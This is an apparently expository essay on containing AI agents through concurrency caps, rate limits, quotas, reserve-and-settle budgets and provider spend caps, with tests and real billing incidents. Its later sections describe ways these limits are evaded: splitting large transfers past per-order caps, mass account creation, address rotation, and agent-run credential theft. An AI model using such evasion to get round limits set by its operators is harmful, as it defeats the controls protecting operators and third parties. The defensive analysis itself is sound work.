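To enforce a concurrency cap, the gateway counts the open requests for each key and admits a new one only if the count is below the cap. It adds one when it admits a request and subtracts one when the request finishes. On average, the number of open requests equals the rate at which they start multiplied by how long each takes. An agent that starts a database query every five seconds makes only 12 requests a minute, which most spike limits would allow. But if each query takes 90 seconds, 18 are soon running at once. A cap of five would refuse the sixth query, 25 seconds after the first.

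The same arithmetic shows why a concurrency cap can't replace a spike limit. If sending an email takes a tenth of a second and the support agent waits for each to finish, it never has more than one request open, so even a cap of one would let all 9,000 emails through.

Requests that arrive together can overload a service that has enough capacity overall. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe running 11 coding agents at once on a single model-provider account. Three crashed when their connections failed, after using about 45,000 tokens each. The service could have handled all 11 in turn, and the researchers judge that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented the crashes.

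Contrary to expectations, a concurrency cap alone did not solve the problem. In a simulation based on the incident, 82% of the agents still failed with only the cap in place, because it did nothing about dropped connections or requests that exceeded the rate limit. The simulated agents gave up at the first error they couldn't recover from, so the failure rate would be lower for agents that retry. The result still shows that a service can exceed its rate limit while staying within its concurrency cap.

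Under a concurrency cap, if a program crashes without reporting that its request has finished, the request keeps its slot, and enough lost slots will block the agent altogether. Guan solves this by storing a start time for each open request and deleting entries older than a set age. If that age is too short, a long query drops out of the count while it is still running. Lowering the cap during an incident doesn't end open requests. In HiveMind's design, the lower cap takes effect only as they finish.

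### When several machines share a limit

Suppose the gateway runs on four machines instead of one, each with its own bucket with b = 20 and r = 10 a minute. A load balancer spreads the support agent's emails evenly among them, so each machine receives 75 attempts in the first minute, more than the 30 it can let through. The bound for that minute is therefore 4 × 30 = 120 emails instead of 30, and the bound for the half hour is 1,280 instead of 320.

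Google Cloud confirms that Apigee's machines don't coordinate their smoothing. The sliding-window option shares counts, but only among machines in the same region. In *SpikeArrest*, another post on a Google forum, a user with eight machines and a limit of one request a minute reports that eight requests got through each minute even with this option on. It's unclear from one report whether the product or its configuration was at fault, but a quick burst of test requests would reveal the same problem elsewhere.

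The operator could give each machine a quarter of the limit, a bucket of five that refills at 2.5 a minute. This again limits the agent to 30 emails in the first minute. But if the load balancer sends all of an agent's requests to the same machine, the agent gets only a quarter of its allowance, and the twelve customers with parcels on the broken-down van won't all hear about it promptly.

A shared counter avoids both problems but has to handle simultaneous requests. In Guan's example, the counter stands at 31 when two requests arrive together. Both machines read 31, add one and write 32, although the correct count is 33. The remedy is to read, check and update the counter in one indivisible step. Guan does this with a small script inside Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory and runs one script at a time.

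Some systems exchange counts only every few seconds to save time. Suppose four machines share a limit of 30 emails per clock minute but compare counts every ten seconds. By the first comparison, the looping agent has attempted 50 emails, and all of them have gone out because each machine has counted only 12 or 13. The combined total is over 30, so the machines then refuse everything until the next minute. The excess of 20 emails depends on the agent's speed and the delay, and adding machines doesn't increase it by much, whereas with separate counters every added machine raises the limit.

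If the gateway can't reach the shared counter, it has to refuse all requests, admit them all or use some other rule. Guan prefers to keep admitting requests, because losing a few counts does less harm than rejecting all legitimate traffic. Whether that holds for the support agent depends on how harmful it would be to admit too many of its requests or to refuse legitimate ones.

Refusing every email during a ten-minute outage delays 20 ordinary ones. Admitting every email does no harm if the agent is working normally, but lets out 3,000 if it is in a loop. If the agent has one half-hour loop in every 20 eight-hour working days, it is looping 1/320 of the time, so admitting everything would release about nine surplus emails per outage on average, which doesn't look reckless.

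The calculation assumes, however, that outages and loops are unrelated. Google Cloud warns that Apigee's spike limit may let requests through under high load, which is when the limit is most likely to be needed against a runaway agent. The harm from allowing or blocking a call also differs by tool. Wrongly sending an email is worse than delaying it, because a sent email can't be recalled, and the difference is far greater for payments. When the counter is unavailable, it makes sense to let a search tool continue and to stop a payment tool. For tools in between, each machine could fall back on its own local bucket, so four machines would together be capped at four times the original limit.

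### A current product: the AgentCore rate limiter

AWS added rate limits to its AgentCore gateway on August 6, 2026. Each rate limit has dimension keys, which determine how the gateway groups requests, and entries, which set the allowed rate for each group. The keys can include the tool, the model or the caller's identity. Suppose an operator groups requests by tool and agent and writes four entries, with an asterisk standing for any value:

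| Tool | Agent | Requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | Support agent | 10 |
| Send email | Newsletter agent | 0 |
| Send email | * | 2 |
| * | * | 60 |

When the support agent sends an email, its request matches the first, third and fourth entries. AWS applies the most specific match, so the limit is ten a minute. A sales agent that sends an email falls under the third entry. Each value the asterisk matches gets its own bucket, so a billing agent could send two emails a minute regardless of how many the sales agent had sent.

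Without the last entry, which is easy to forget, a request to any other tool would match no entry, and the gateway would skip this rate limit, leaving only AWS's own limit for the account. AWS's *LimitEntry* allows asterisks only at the end of the list of keys. Because the tool is listed before the agent here, the operator can't write an entry that covers the newsletter agent across all tools. That requires a separate rate limit with the agent as its only key.

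A request must pass every rate limit that applies to it. In AWS's example, a group of users shares 100 requests a minute, and each member may make 20. A user who has made 20 must wait even if the group has 80 left, and once the group has used its 100, everyone in it must wait. The gateway checks the limits with the most keys first and stops at the first refusal, so once a looping agent has used up its own limit, its refused requests don't count against the group's.

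A rate of zero blocks all the newsletter agent's emails. When Kamino (2026) set one model's rate to zero in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, the gateway rejected even the first call to that model, while calls to another went through. An operator can use a zero rate as an emergency stop, but AWS says changes take up to 30 seconds to apply. In 30 seconds, the looping support agent attempts 150 more emails, and its existing limit lets about five through. A permanent ban belongs in the permission policy because the gateway lets requests through when its rate-limiting service fails.

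The request limits behave like token buckets, with a burst size that the operator doesn't choose. AWS's examples set a rate and a period but no burst. Kamino left a gateway idle, then sent rapid calls against a limit of two a minute, and 14 in a row went through. Kamino attributes this to permits that had built up in the bucket, though several machines with separate counters could produce the same result. Either way, an operator who sets the support agent's limit at ten a minute can't assume that b is 20. The operator can test the burst size by letting the gateway sit idle and then sending a burst of calls to a harmless test tool.

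The gateway can also cap concurrency. AWS's blog calls this setting "connections per second", but AWS's *Rate limit metrics* defines it as the number of requests in progress at any moment.

The longest period AWS's *RateConfig* allows is a minute, so these limits can't set the support agent's daily quota. With a burst of 20 and a refill of ten a minute, an agent stuck in an unnoticed loop could take 4,820 actions in an eight-hour day.

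## The quota: capping a total

The support agent's daily quota would end that loop at 2,000 emails. If the agent starts with a full bucket and an unused quota, its 2,000th email goes out after 3 hours and 18 minutes, and the gateway then refuses every email until midnight.

A quota keeps a running total of what an agent has used. Each admitted request increases the total, by one for an email or by the price of the call for a model call. The total resets to zero when the period ends, like the count in a fixed window.

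### What a reset at midnight allows

A daily quota has the same weakness at midnight as a fixed window at its boundary. Suppose the support agent has no spike limit and has sent nothing all day. A loop that starts at 23:53 sends 2,000 emails before midnight and 2,000 more by 00:06:40, without exceeding the quota on either day.

The spike limit lets the agent send only 320 emails in half an hour, so the midnight reset hardly affects a short loop, but it does matter when nobody notices a loop for days. Suppose the agent has sent its usual 960 emails by 18:00 on Friday, then falls into a loop until someone arrives at 08:00 on Monday. It sends the remaining 1,040 emails in its daily quota on Friday evening and 2,000 more on each of the next three days, 7,040 in all. A rolling 24-hour total would prevent the double allowance around midnight, but the agent would still send about 5,000 emails over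 the weekend.

The operator can avoid this by keeping a blocked agent blocked after the quota resets. Microsoft describes such a rule in a post about TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend. Once TokenOps halts a task, it refuses every later call until an operator resumes the task. With that rule, the weekend loop would end after 1,040 emails.

Google Cloud's spend caps pause new usage of a service when it reaches its monthly budget and reset automatically each month, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). An agent that reaches its cap on the 31st can therefore start spending again on the 1st, even if the fault that caused the overspending hasn't been fixed.

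### A budget for each task

A task budget is a quota that lasts for one task and never resets. Suppose a company allows $2,000 a month for 1,000 tasks. Under a monthly cap alone, one looping task can spend the whole $2,000 and leave nothing for the other 999. Adding a budget of $2 per task limits the looping task to $2.

A monthly cap that relies on billing data can't stop a runaway task, because the total is only known after the fact. Microsoft argues that this is true of all monthly caps, but a gateway that keeps its own count can enforce one while the task is running. Even then, it may act only after the task has used up everyone else's share.

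A task budget doesn't limit the number of tasks. If the host restarts each failed task as a new one, every restart gets another $2, so an operator also needs the monthly cap to limit total spending. For the support agent, a task could be one customer's case. A budget of five emails per case would end the parcel loop after five copies, unless the fault also made the agent open a new case each time.

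Microsoft compared agents with and without TokenOps in 27 trials. With TokenOps, the average cost of a run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that succeeded within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The rise is partly due to how Microsoft measured success, since a run without controls counted as a failure if it finished its work but exceeded the cap. TokenOps also switches to a cheaper model and shortens the prompt at about 80% of the budget, which accounts for some of the saving.

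### Reserve and settle

An email always counts as one, so the gateway can check the quota exactly before sending it, but the price of a model call depends on how much the model writes and can't be calculated until the call finishes. The easiest solution is to let the call run, add its price to the ledger afterwards and refuse the next call if the total has reached the cap. This allows one call to take the total over the cap. If a task has spent $0.95 of a $1.00 budget and the next call costs $0.40, the total is $1.35. When the host keeps old results, each call tends to cost more than the one before, so the call that exceeds the cap is often the most expensive so far.

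To prevent the overshoot, the gateway can reserve the most a call could cost before making it. It can calculate this maximum if the request limits the length of the model's output. If the budget can't cover the reservation, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise, it deducts the actual cost after the call and returns the rest to the budget.

Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A call with 50,000 input tokens and at most 10,000 output tokens can cost no more than $0.10 + $0.10 = $0.20. If the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.12 and $0.08 returns to the budget. The table shows this call and two that go less well.

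| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task starts with $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| The first call reserves $0.20 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| The first call settles at $0.12 | $0.12 | $0.00 | $0.88 |
| The second call reserves $0.20 | $0.12 | $0.20 | $0.68 |
| The connection drops, and the gateway charges the full $0.20 | $0.32 | $0.00 | $0.68 |
| The third call reserves $0.20 | $0.32 | $0.20 | $0.48 |
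| The host crashes before sending the third call, and the gateway releases the $0.20 | $0.32 | $0.00 | $0.68 |

The treatment of the last two calls follows *Agent libOS*, which describes the full procedure. It distinguishes a reservation from a preflight check, which tests whether an amount would fit but doesn't hold it, so another process can use the same allowance before the call goes out.

The runtime (the software layer underneath the agent) first makes the reservation and records the intended action in a single database transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other. Then it checks the permissions and destination again, in case they have changed, and sends the request. When the call ends, the runtime classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown before settling the reservation. An accounting error at that point can't undo an action that has already happened, so the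 reservation stays in the ledger until the runtime can resolve it.

If there is no stored record after a crash, the runtime had not yet sent anything to the provider. If there is a record and the runtime can certify that sending never began, it releases the reservation. If it can't certify this, the provider may have acted, and the outcome is unknown.

*Agent libOS* never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a crash as evidence that nothing happened. When the outcome is unknown and there is no better measurement, the runtime counts the full reserved amount against the quota. It doesn't repeat the call automatically, because that might send a second email or make a second payment. If the provider keeps receipts and the developer has added a way to look them up, the runtime can use them to check what happened.

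In the running example, the support agent's email tool reports an error after each successful send. If the ledger subtracted emails reported as failed, the count would keep returning to zero and the quota would never take effect. A ledger that counts every email that may have gone out stops the loop at 2,000.

If the quota charges the maximum for every timeout, five timeouts at $0.20 each during a provider outage would use up the whole $1.00 budget, even if the provider billed nothing. That seems acceptable for email and payments, where mistakenly refunding the budget allows another irreversible action. For a search tool that costs a fraction of a cent, the operator could reasonably be more generous with refunds.

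*Agent libOS* counts model calls, tokens, bytes, processor time and similar resources, but not money. If the connection fails and the runtime retries within one call, it still counts only one call, so the count can be lower than the number of requests on the provider's bill. A cap in dollars also needs prices, which involve further assumptions.

### When the guarantee holds

Reserve and settle keeps spending within the cap on one condition: each reservation must be at least as large as the real cost of the call. Let B be the cap, and let call number i reserve r_i and really cost c_i. The gateway admits a call only if the money spent, the money already reserved and the new reservation add up to no more than B. When the call settles, c_i takes the place of r_i. As long as c_i ≤ r_i, this replacement can't increase the total:

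total of real costs ≤ total spent or reserved ≤ B

If a call costs $0.05 more than its reservation, spending can end up $0.05 above the cap, and several such calls can add up.

Khan's *Token Budgets*, the source of the catalogue of overruns, also tests a ledger of this kind and lists what the condition depends on. The gateway must not underestimate the number of input tokens. The provider must respect the maximum output length, report its charges correctly and keep its prices unchanged during the session.

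Input is hard to estimate because each provider splits text into tokens differently and may add its own text, for instance when it expands tool descriptions. Khan's software counts bytes instead of tokens, which usually gives a higher number, and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. The doubling was necessary because, on requests with nested tool descriptions, the provider's count was up to 1.88 times the undoubled estimate.

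This caution makes the software reserve far too much. *Token Budgets* puts the default reservation at four to six times the real cost. Over 5,190 calls, the mean was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so a minority of calls with huge reservations pulled up the average. An estimator that adjusts to earlier calls lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens in advance lowered it to nearly 1, but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

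An agent can't spend the surplus until the call ends, and it also has to stop before the budget is empty. In a live test with a $0.05 cap, Khan's software served 22 of 40 small tasks and refused the other 18. The agent had spent $0.0404, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. Without a cap, all 40 tasks would have cost an estimated $0.073.

Models with hidden reasoning are an exception to the guarantee. They write intermediate notes that the user never receives but still pays for. According to *Token Budgets*, these notes can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the maximum output length in the request doesn't limit them, so the reservation can be far too small. Khan recommends using the provider's own setting for reasoning length as the main control and adding the cost of the reasoning to each reservation. A limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about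 1.5 cents a call. Where a provider's output limit does include the hidden tokens, the ordinary calculation works, so an operator should check what the limit covers.

The ledger also depends on the provider's reports of what each call cost. Users of the agent framework Pydantic AI have reported several cases of missing or incorrect usage figures. Khan simulated 1,000 sessions at each of several levels of under-reporting. With correct reports, no session exceeded its cap. When the provider reported half the real cost, 666 sessions did, and the average excess across all 1,000 was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the ledger with the real bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%, but real bills often arrive too late for this.

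### Step limits and late checks under test

Many operators cap the number of steps an agent may take and assume this also caps the cost. *Token Budgets* tested that assumption. Khan recreated a reported fault in which an agent keeps retrying a database query, set a spending cap of $0.0054, and ran the agent ten times with each combination of control and model. The table gives the average total spending as a percentage of the spending cap.

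| Control | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI, limit of 5 steps | 80% | 1,395% | no run finished |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
| Cost check after each call, inside the agent's program | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| Cost check after each call, in a gateway | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Khan's reservation before each call | 12% | 0% | 34% |

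The highest figure, 1,395%, means that the agent spent about 14 times its budget, or 7.5 cents, while staying within five steps. The comparison shows how poorly steps predict cost. The same four turns cost a third of the budget with one model and nine times the budget with another. This doesn't mean that step limits fail at their intended purpose, and the developers of these frameworks never intended them to limit price.

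The two late checks did much better, overshooting by roughly the price of one call, as expected. That was a large share of such a tiny budget, but an excess of a few tenths of a cent would be negligible on a budget of $50.

The 0% for Claude Haiku occurred because the reservation for the first call was larger than the budget, so the agent did nothing. In separate runs without a cap, the same model stopped on its own after three steps, having spent 66% of that budget. The reservations may therefore have blocked a task that the budget could have covered. A simplified version of Khan's method used a cruder estimate and reserved too little, so the agent spent 168% of the cap with Claude Haiku and 153% with Llama.

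With a larger budget of $0.02, which left room for some calls, the other five controls all exceeded the budget in each of 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4, while Khan's software never did. Those runs used a setting that makes a model's answers almost identical each time, so together they are little more informative than a single run. The software also stayed within the cap in all 160 further runs with more varied answers, which are better evidence.

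### Five sub-agents and one dollar

A task can overspend its quota even if every estimate in the ledger is right. Suppose a task has $1.00 left and the agent hands work to five sub-agents at once. Each sub-agent reads a balance of $1.00, finds that its $0.40 call fits, and starts the call. Together, the five calls cost $2.00.

Each check was correct when it was made. The problem is the gap between reading the balance and changing it, which can last many seconds for a model call. Making the final subtraction indivisible, as a shared request counter does, isn't enough, because the ledger would record the $2.00 accurately but only after the money had been spent.

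The gateway has to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step before each call. The first sub-agent then reserves $0.40, leaving $0.60, and the second reserves another $0.40, leaving $0.20. The gateway refuses the other three, so the two calls cost at most $0.80. If they cost less than that, the gateway returns the difference to the budget, which may leave enough for a third call.

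Alternatively, the agent can split the budget before it starts the sub-agents. Five equal shares of $0.20 would be too small for a $0.40 call. Two sub-agents with $0.50 each could each make one call and return the unused $0.10. Splitting needs no shared ledger while the sub-agents are running, but one share can run out while another still has money left.

*Token Budgets* tested the race with three sub-agents on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each call cost 23 thousandths of a cent, and the versions with reservations set aside 31 for each call. Amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent.

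| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent | Trials over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One balance, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The lock in the second version makes the other sub-agents wait while one checks the balance and reserves money. This version prevented the overshoot but refused more work than necessary. Two calls would have cost 46 in total, well within the budget, but their reservations totaled 62, which exceeded it. If a refused sub-agent had tried again after the first call settled, 37 would have been available, enough for its reservation.

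The racing version overshot every time because three calls at 23 each total 69, which is more than the budget of 60. When Khan raised the budget to 69 or more, the same faulty code stayed within it, so a developer who tests with a generous budget may never notice the race. The 30 trials were again almost identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it occurs in practice.

Khan's method uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. If a programmer tries to copy a budget or give the same one to two sub-agents, the program doesn't compile. The two tests with equal shares used this method. The test with a lock used an ordinary counter in Python, a more common language, and stayed within budget just as reliably. A locked counter in Rust did too, although that test used a much shorter prompt. For a single agent, where no simultaneous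 updates can conflict, a four-line Python counter also matched Khan's software.

The Rust method adds protection against a forgotten lock. This is useful because the faulty version looks correct and passes many tests. But the method helps only programs written in Rust, and Khan estimates that seven or eight out of ten incidents in the catalogue involved Python. It also works only within a single running program, so sub-agents on several machines need a shared ledger.

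While testing TokenOps, Microsoft found that two agents with a $2 budget for one task could together spend $4 while every local check passed. The research agent and the summarising agent ran as separate programs, and each kept its own count from zero. Timing was not the cause, since the summariser started only after the research agent had finished. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger. By default, each program still reads a local copy of the count and updates the ledger after the call, which saves a trip across the network but means that sub-agents running in parallel could act on an outdated balance. TokenOps has a stricter setting that reads the ledger before every call, and the delay is probably worth it when sub-agents run in parallel.

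A cap on total spending doesn't ensure that sub-agents share the budget fairly. When Khan let four sub-agents draw on one pool of $0.05, they spent only $0.04 in total. But one made 11 calls and another made 2, because the pool handled requests in the order they arrived.

### Alerts, delayed caps and hard limits

A quota caps a total only if reaching the cap stops the next call. Many cloud budgets only email the owner an alert when spending passes a threshold, and the calls continue until someone acts on it. A hard limit refuses further calls. Some products do cut off spending, but only after a delay.

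Google Cloud's spend caps have this kind of delay. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project and relies on estimated costs before discounts. The estimates are available much sooner than the final figures, which can take more than a day. Enforcement still isn't instant, though, and Google Cloud bills customers for whatever they use before the cap takes effect. InfoQ lists only four covered services: the Gemini API (Google's paid access to its models), the Agent Platform, Cloud Run and Cloud Run functions.

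Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for the caps that customers set on Gemini projects. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute. At that rate, a ten-minute delay would add over $8,000 beyond the cap. For a slower fault, such as an agent that wastes $20 a day, the delay doesn't matter and the cap still limits the total.

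Some customers discovered in 2026 that their caps did not hold. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026), a report for the technology news site The Register, describes the case of Rod Danan, who runs a job interview preparation company. Danan used Google Maps in the company's product, had never paid more than $50 a month, and believed that spending caps were in place. In March, an email announced a charge of $3,000. Another $5,000 followed within five minutes, while Danan was looking for the cause. By the time Danan shut down the access, the total was $10,138, almost all of it for generating videos and images, which the company had never done.

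Another customer told Johnson about a cap that should have stopped any bill above $250. Google said it can raise such caps to $100,000 without asking the customer, once an account is more than a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. Google's *Billing*, a guide for Gemini customers, lists a $250 cap for new paying accounts. The cap rises to $2,000 after $100 in payments and three days, and to between $20,000 and $100,000 or more after $1,000 in payments and 30 days.

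A cap that grows with a customer's payment history makes sense as a limit on how much credit Google extends, but it is useless for containment because customers with the longest records of modest spending have the highest caps. Google refunded Danan and another customer after the report appeared, but kept its policy of raising caps automatically.

An Australian consultant, Jesse Davies, lost even more in one night. Davies had set a budget of A$10 and woke up to a bill of A$25,672.86 (about US$18,400), according to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*. The bill was about 13 times a separate spending cap of US$1,400. An attacker had found a forgotten key in a published project and used it to send more than 60,000 requests. Davies had followed much of the usual security advice, including two-factor authentication and a different key for each project.

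These cases involved stolen access, not a faulty agent. Google told Johnson that most such cases begin when customers accidentally leak their keys, and that the problem is industry-wide. Danan disputes this account of what happened. Google had instructed customers to put their Maps keys on public web pages, and later let the same keys authorize paid use of Gemini. Either way, a runaway agent would be subject to the same caps and could spend the money just as quickly.

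The thefts also show why an operator needs a limit at the provider. A thief with a stolen key doesn't go through the operator's gateway, so a task budget there has no effect. The provider's cap covers every call made with the key, but it doesn't separate spending by task, and it applies only to the provider's own services. Torii, a vendor of business software, points out that Google can cap a Gemini project but can't see what the same team spends on Claude.

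Other providers have similar controls. *Token Budgets* mentions spending limits for whole organisations at OpenAI and for individual workspaces at Anthropic, and recommends them as an outer safeguard around the operator's own budget for each agent. But providers can change these controls. Torii reports that OpenAI removed its hard caps on API spending earlier in 2026 and restored them on July 22. In between, an operator relying on the cap would have had no hard limit at OpenAI. An operator can test a cap by setting it to one dollar on a spare project and making calls until they are refused.

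## What is counted, and against whose allowance

A one-dollar cap on model calls does little to limit email, because a model can request twenty emails in a single response that costs a few cents. The gateway has to count the emails themselves and count them against the right key. If it counts the wrong thing or uses the wrong key, an agent can do a lot of damage while its recorded usage barely rises.

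### Choosing the unit

Requests are the easiest unit to count because the gateway doesn't have to read their contents. But a limit on requests doesn't limit how much each request does. If a database tool accepts a list of records to delete, an agent can delete 10,000 records in one request, whereas deleting them one at a time would take 10,000 requests and soon reach the agent's limit.

The gateway can count the items in the list instead. But a command like "delete every customer who hasn't ordered since 2020" gives no number of records, so the database has to enforce the limit. It can delete the records provisionally, count them, and restore them all if there are more than, say, 50.

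An attacker can also split one large action into many small ones. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a company's purchasing agents, each with a rate limit and a $50,000 cap per order. An attack that split a $1.5 million transfer into smaller pieces got all of it past these limits. A shared ledger that limited the total money at risk let through only $459,000, however small the pieces were. The ledger counted 52 cents of each dollar spent as at risk and had a limit of $250,000, so it could never have admitted more than about $481,000.

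| Unit | What it limits well | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Retry loops | One call that changes thousands of records |
| Tokens | Long inputs and outputs | Short tool calls with serious effects |
| Money | Runaway bills | Harm that costs the operator nothing, such as spam |
| Bytes | Bulk copying of data | A short file of passwords |
| Records changed | Mass edits and deletions | One change to a critical record |
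| People contacted | Mass mailings | Hundreds of copies to one customer |

The number of tokens an agent uses has little to do with the effects of its actions. tianpan.co's *The Budget Cap That Fires After the Action Already Shipped* compares a 100-token call that deletes a customer's record with 50,000 tokens of reasoning that calls no tools. The blog post recommends accounting for tokens and actions separately.

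For the support agent, the operator needs to cap both the number of people contacted and the number of emails to each customer. The parcel loop writes to the same customer every time, so the count of people contacted would stay at one, but a cap of three emails a day per customer would end the loop after the third copy. To enforce that cap, the gateway has to store whom the agent has written to, which is very little data for 2,000 emails.

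Some products limit several units at once. GitHub's Agentic Workflows let agents work on software projects, for example by creating issues (posts that report a bug or a task). According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent can create one issue per run by default, with at most ten attachments of 1 MB each. Without the limits on attachments, a single permitted issue could carry a company's whole customer list.

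### Weighting actions by consequence

An operator who wants one budget for several kinds of action can give each kind a weight. The tianpan.co post sorts actions into four levels: free ones such as isolated reads, cheap ones that the agent can undo, expensive ones such as payments and messages to customers, and irreversible ones. The table below uses a similar scale for the support agent, assuming it has a few more tools and a daily budget of 10,000 points.

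| Action | Points | Most in a day if the agent does nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0 | No limit |
| Save a draft reply | 1 | 10,000 |
| Email one customer | 5 | 2,000 |
| Refund up to $50 | 100 | 100 |
| Delete one customer record | 1,000 | 10 |

An ordinary day's 960 emails use 4,800 points, and an email loop stops at 2,000 emails, as it does under the daily quota. Deleting 10,000 records in one call would use ten million points, so the gateway would reject it.

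A shared budget lets an agent trade minor actions for serious ones. On a day when it sends no emails, the support agent could use all its points to delete ten customer records. If the company can't tolerate ten wrong deletions, it needs a separate cap on deletions.

Counting lookups as zero is also risky, because an agent that reads 10,000 orders may be preparing to leak them, even though reading changes nothing. A separate cap on records read would limit how many it could leak. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) also gives read-only tools a penalty of 0, with 1 for reversible changes and 4 for irreversible or externally visible actions such as sending email. It acknowledges that fixed levels for each tool can't capture risks that depend on the sequence of actions.

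One objection is that the weights are guesses, since nobody has measured whether deleting a record is 200 times as bad as sending an email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* replies that only the order of the levels and a large enough gap between them matter, not the exact values. That is reasonable in the paper, where software uses the penalties to choose the least risky way to complete a task. In a quota, however, the exact values determine how much the agent can do, so halving the weight of a refund doubles the number of refunds it can issue.

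An operator can calculate some weights from expected losses. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should act, multiplies the probability that an action is wrong by the consequence if it is, and can add up the results in a ledger. Suppose one refund in a hundred is wrong and a wrong refund costs $50. The expected loss is then 50 cents per refund, or $50 for the 100 refunds in the table. But if the agent gets stuck in a loop, all 100 may be wrong, for a loss of $5,000. *CASEL* estimates the probability again at every step, but this helps only if the estimate rises once the loop starts, so for containment it is safer to assume that every action is wrong.

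Mohammadi's ledger charges each action a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any recovery, so a cancelled draft order counts for far less than a signed long-term contract. A trusted registry classifies each action, because a compromised agent could describe a final payment as refundable. If the registry doesn't recognise an action, it uses the matching class with the highest estimated loss. Mohammadi still calls pricing the central open problem. If the registry misclassifies an action, or one event causes many losses together, the real loss can exceed the amount in the ledger.

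Counting requests also relies on a guess about weights, because it gives every action a weight of one. A deletion then counts the same as a lookup, which is a worse guess than any weight in the table.

### Choosing the key

Each of the usual choices of key leaves a gap.

| Key | What the limit contains | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| User | One person's use across all tasks | An agent that does a little harm to each of many users |
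| Agent | One faulty agent | Many agents that fail together |
| Task | A loop within one task | An agent that keeps starting new tasks |
| Tool | All use of one function | The same action through another tool |
| Credential | Use of one set of login details | An agent that has several sets |
| Organisation | The total for everyone | One agent that uses up the whole allowance |

Arcjet's *How to Enforce Token and Spend Budgets on AI Agents*, a guide from a security vendor, recommends counting by user or session for anything that customers use. This protects a chatbot against a customer who keeps calling an expensive tool. It would do little to stop the support agent if a fault made it write once to each of 9,000 customers, because each customer's count would be one.

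If several agents share a key, one of them can block the others even when they are working normally. Suppose a billing agent draws on the same bucket of email permits as the support agent. Once the support agent's loop has emptied the bucket, a new permit becomes available every six seconds. The loop tries again every 0.2 seconds, so it takes each permit almost immediately. An email from the billing agent gets through only if it arrives after a permit becomes available and before the loop's next attempt, a chance of at most one in thirty.

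Separate limits prevent this, but they don't cap the total, so operators combine keys. The company could allow five emails per case, three a day to any customer, 2,000 a day from the support agent and 5,000 a day from all its agents together. Each email has to pass all four limits, and the gateway should check them all before counting the email against any. Otherwise, an email blocked by the company-wide cap will still count against the support agent's allowance. Mohammadi's design checks the ledgers for the agent, its workflow and the company in one indivisible step, and reserves the amount in all of them or none.

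Exemptions can undermine a rate limit even when it counts runs against the right account. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a limit on how often each user can trigger an agent, such as five runs an hour. By default, the limit exempts everyone with permission to change the project's code. This makes sense if the concern is strangers who trigger the agent by posting comments, but it also exempts a faulty script running under a maintainer's account unless the operator removes the exemption.

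### How agents and attackers multiply identities

A limit of 2,000 emails per account becomes 20,000 for anyone with ten accounts. Sometimes a new identity takes no effort. Arcjet warns against counting usage by a request header or an argument that the model fills in, because an attacker can change the value with every call and never run out of allowance.

The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals and state-backed groups that automate account creation to get around the usage limits of AI models. One group tried a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, and that reportedly gets past CAPTCHAs and text-message checks. Another group pooled accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single access point. This use of many false identities, called a Sybil attack, turns a per-account limit into a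 limit on how fast the attacker can register accounts.

Network addresses are often easier to change than accounts. The September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a theft of login details that AI agents largely carried out themselves. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up the agents there with an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of written instructions. The attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in under six hours, compromising thousands of third-party login details. The agents managed the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and rotated network addresses without manual help.

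An agent can get around any limit that counts by address if it rotates through many addresses. If a website allows 20 requests a minute from each address, an agent with 100 addresses can make 2,000 a minute. Blocking the addresses was also a poor option in this case. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) explains that the traffic came from the victim's own addresses and looked legitimate, so blocking them might have shut out the victim's real staff and customers.

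The techniques were not new, and CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers considered the campaign's speed and independence more significant. Services that relied on per-address limits were already vulnerable, but an attacker once had to write the address-rotation software or run it by hand. Google said in September that it had not yet observed fully autonomous attacks in the wild, but *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company had identified one by mid-November.

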